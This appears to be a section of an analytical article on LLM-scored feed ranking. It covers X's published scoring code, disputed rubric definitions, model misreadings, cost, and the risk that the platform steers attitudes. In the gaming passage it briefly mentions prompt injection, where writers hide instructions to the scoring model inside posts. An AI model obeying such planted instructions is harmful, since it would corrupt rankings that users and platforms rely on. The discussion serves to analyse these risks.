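### What X's code shows

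X's published code also includes models that score text. X announced new components for "content understanding" in the notes to its 15 May 2026 release. Aras describes these components in *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed*, citing the file and line for each finding. One identifies a post's topics and gives it a quality score and a "slop" score (slang for low-grade content that people or machines churn out). Another scores a reply from 0 to 3, considering both the reply and the surrounding conversation.

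A scorer that reads the conversation could distinguish a friendly reply from a hostile one, which X's weight on a predicted reply cannot do. But Aras found nothing in the code to show where the score appears in the product. The weights that X published in August are for things a viewer might do, so the score might instead set the order of replies under a post, which would fit the file's name, "reply_ranking".

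X has also left out the prompts, the instructions that tell the model what to look for. *What's missing*, an anonymous list of gaps in the code, reports that the August release still omits them, though the list deserves some caution. Without the prompts, nobody outside X can tell whether a reply scores a 3 for being kind, informative or funny.

### Contested definitions and misread posts

A rubric assigns a numerical score to a disputed concept. In the rubric by Jia and colleagues, a post scores higher for partisan animosity if it contains "emotion or exaggeration". A furious post about a real abuse of power would therefore rank below a calm one, so Rossini's objection to civility applies here too.

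The experiments partly address this objection. Neither Jia and colleagues nor Piccardi and colleagues found a significant difference between the parties in how the reranking affected people's hostility. This doesn't show that the rubric demotes each side's posts fairly, or that users accept the definition. Participants in Jia and colleagues' study were much more likely to think the feed threatened free speech when warnings covered the posts than when the feed moved them down or replaced them. But unlike a warning, a missing post is invisible to readers. In the X experiment, 74% of participants noticed no effect on their experience, so a lack of objections doesn't show that users consent to the change.

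Models may also misread irony, dialect or jokes between friends. The studies measured average agreement between models and human raters, which can hide large errors about a small group. Suppose 5% of posts are in a dialect that the model misjudges half the time, and it judges 92% of the rest correctly. Its overall accuracy is still about 90%. Jia and colleagues warn about this risk but didn't measure it separately.

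Giving the model a whole thread should help it recognize irony, but the thread may not show that two people trading insults are old friends. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues gave GPT-4o a post's words, images and links but not its author, and they acknowledge that a post's meaning can depend on who wrote it.

### Gaming, cost and control

How writers would respond to a platform-wide change is still conjecture, because none of these experiments could test it. In the live ones, the extension changed what a few thousand readers saw, so the people who wrote the posts had no reason to adapt. Stray and colleagues expect that a platform-wide change would encourage politicians and journalists to be more constructive, so the full benefit might be larger than they measured. But writers might also game the score, as Goodhart's law suggests. If the rubric rewards giving reasons, they could add reasons to their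 insults or ask a chatbot to make their contempt sound thoughtful. Jia and colleagues also mention prompt injection, where a writer hides instructions to the model inside a post.

The cost at full scale is also uncertain and depends heavily on design. Jia and colleagues used a separate prompt for each of their eight attitudes, while Jahanbakhsh and colleagues scored all 19 values with one. A platform needs to score a post only once, however many people see it, but a conversation keeps changing. If a model reprocesses the whole thread after every comment, it processes a total of 105 comments by the time the thread has 14, and about 500,000 by the time it has 1,000. The platform could save money by rescoring less often or by training a smaller model on the larger one's outputs, as Jia and colleagues suggest. Speed seems manageable, since Piccardi and colleagues' extension added about three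 seconds when people first opened the feed, and a platform could avoid most of that delay by scoring posts as people publish them.

The experiment on X provides the most direct evidence that whoever controls the scoring can push a population's attitudes in either direction. The same rubric that made people feel warmer towards the other party made them feel colder when the researchers reversed its use. Most people may not notice such a push. Engagement ranking also gives a platform influence over its users, but a rubric lets the platform target a particular attitude.

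Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' sliders would give users some of that control, within a list of values that someone else has chosen. They warn that this could leave people in a feed that only confirms their views, and suggest limiting how far anyone can turn a value up or down. Platforms could also publish their rubrics so that people can dispute them, but this makes gaming easier, since a writer who knows that giving reasons raises a post's score can add some. A platform could compromise by publishing the definition and the results of the checks against human raters while keeping the exact prompt private. Outsiders would then have to trust that the live model follows the published definition, unless an independent auditor could inspect it.
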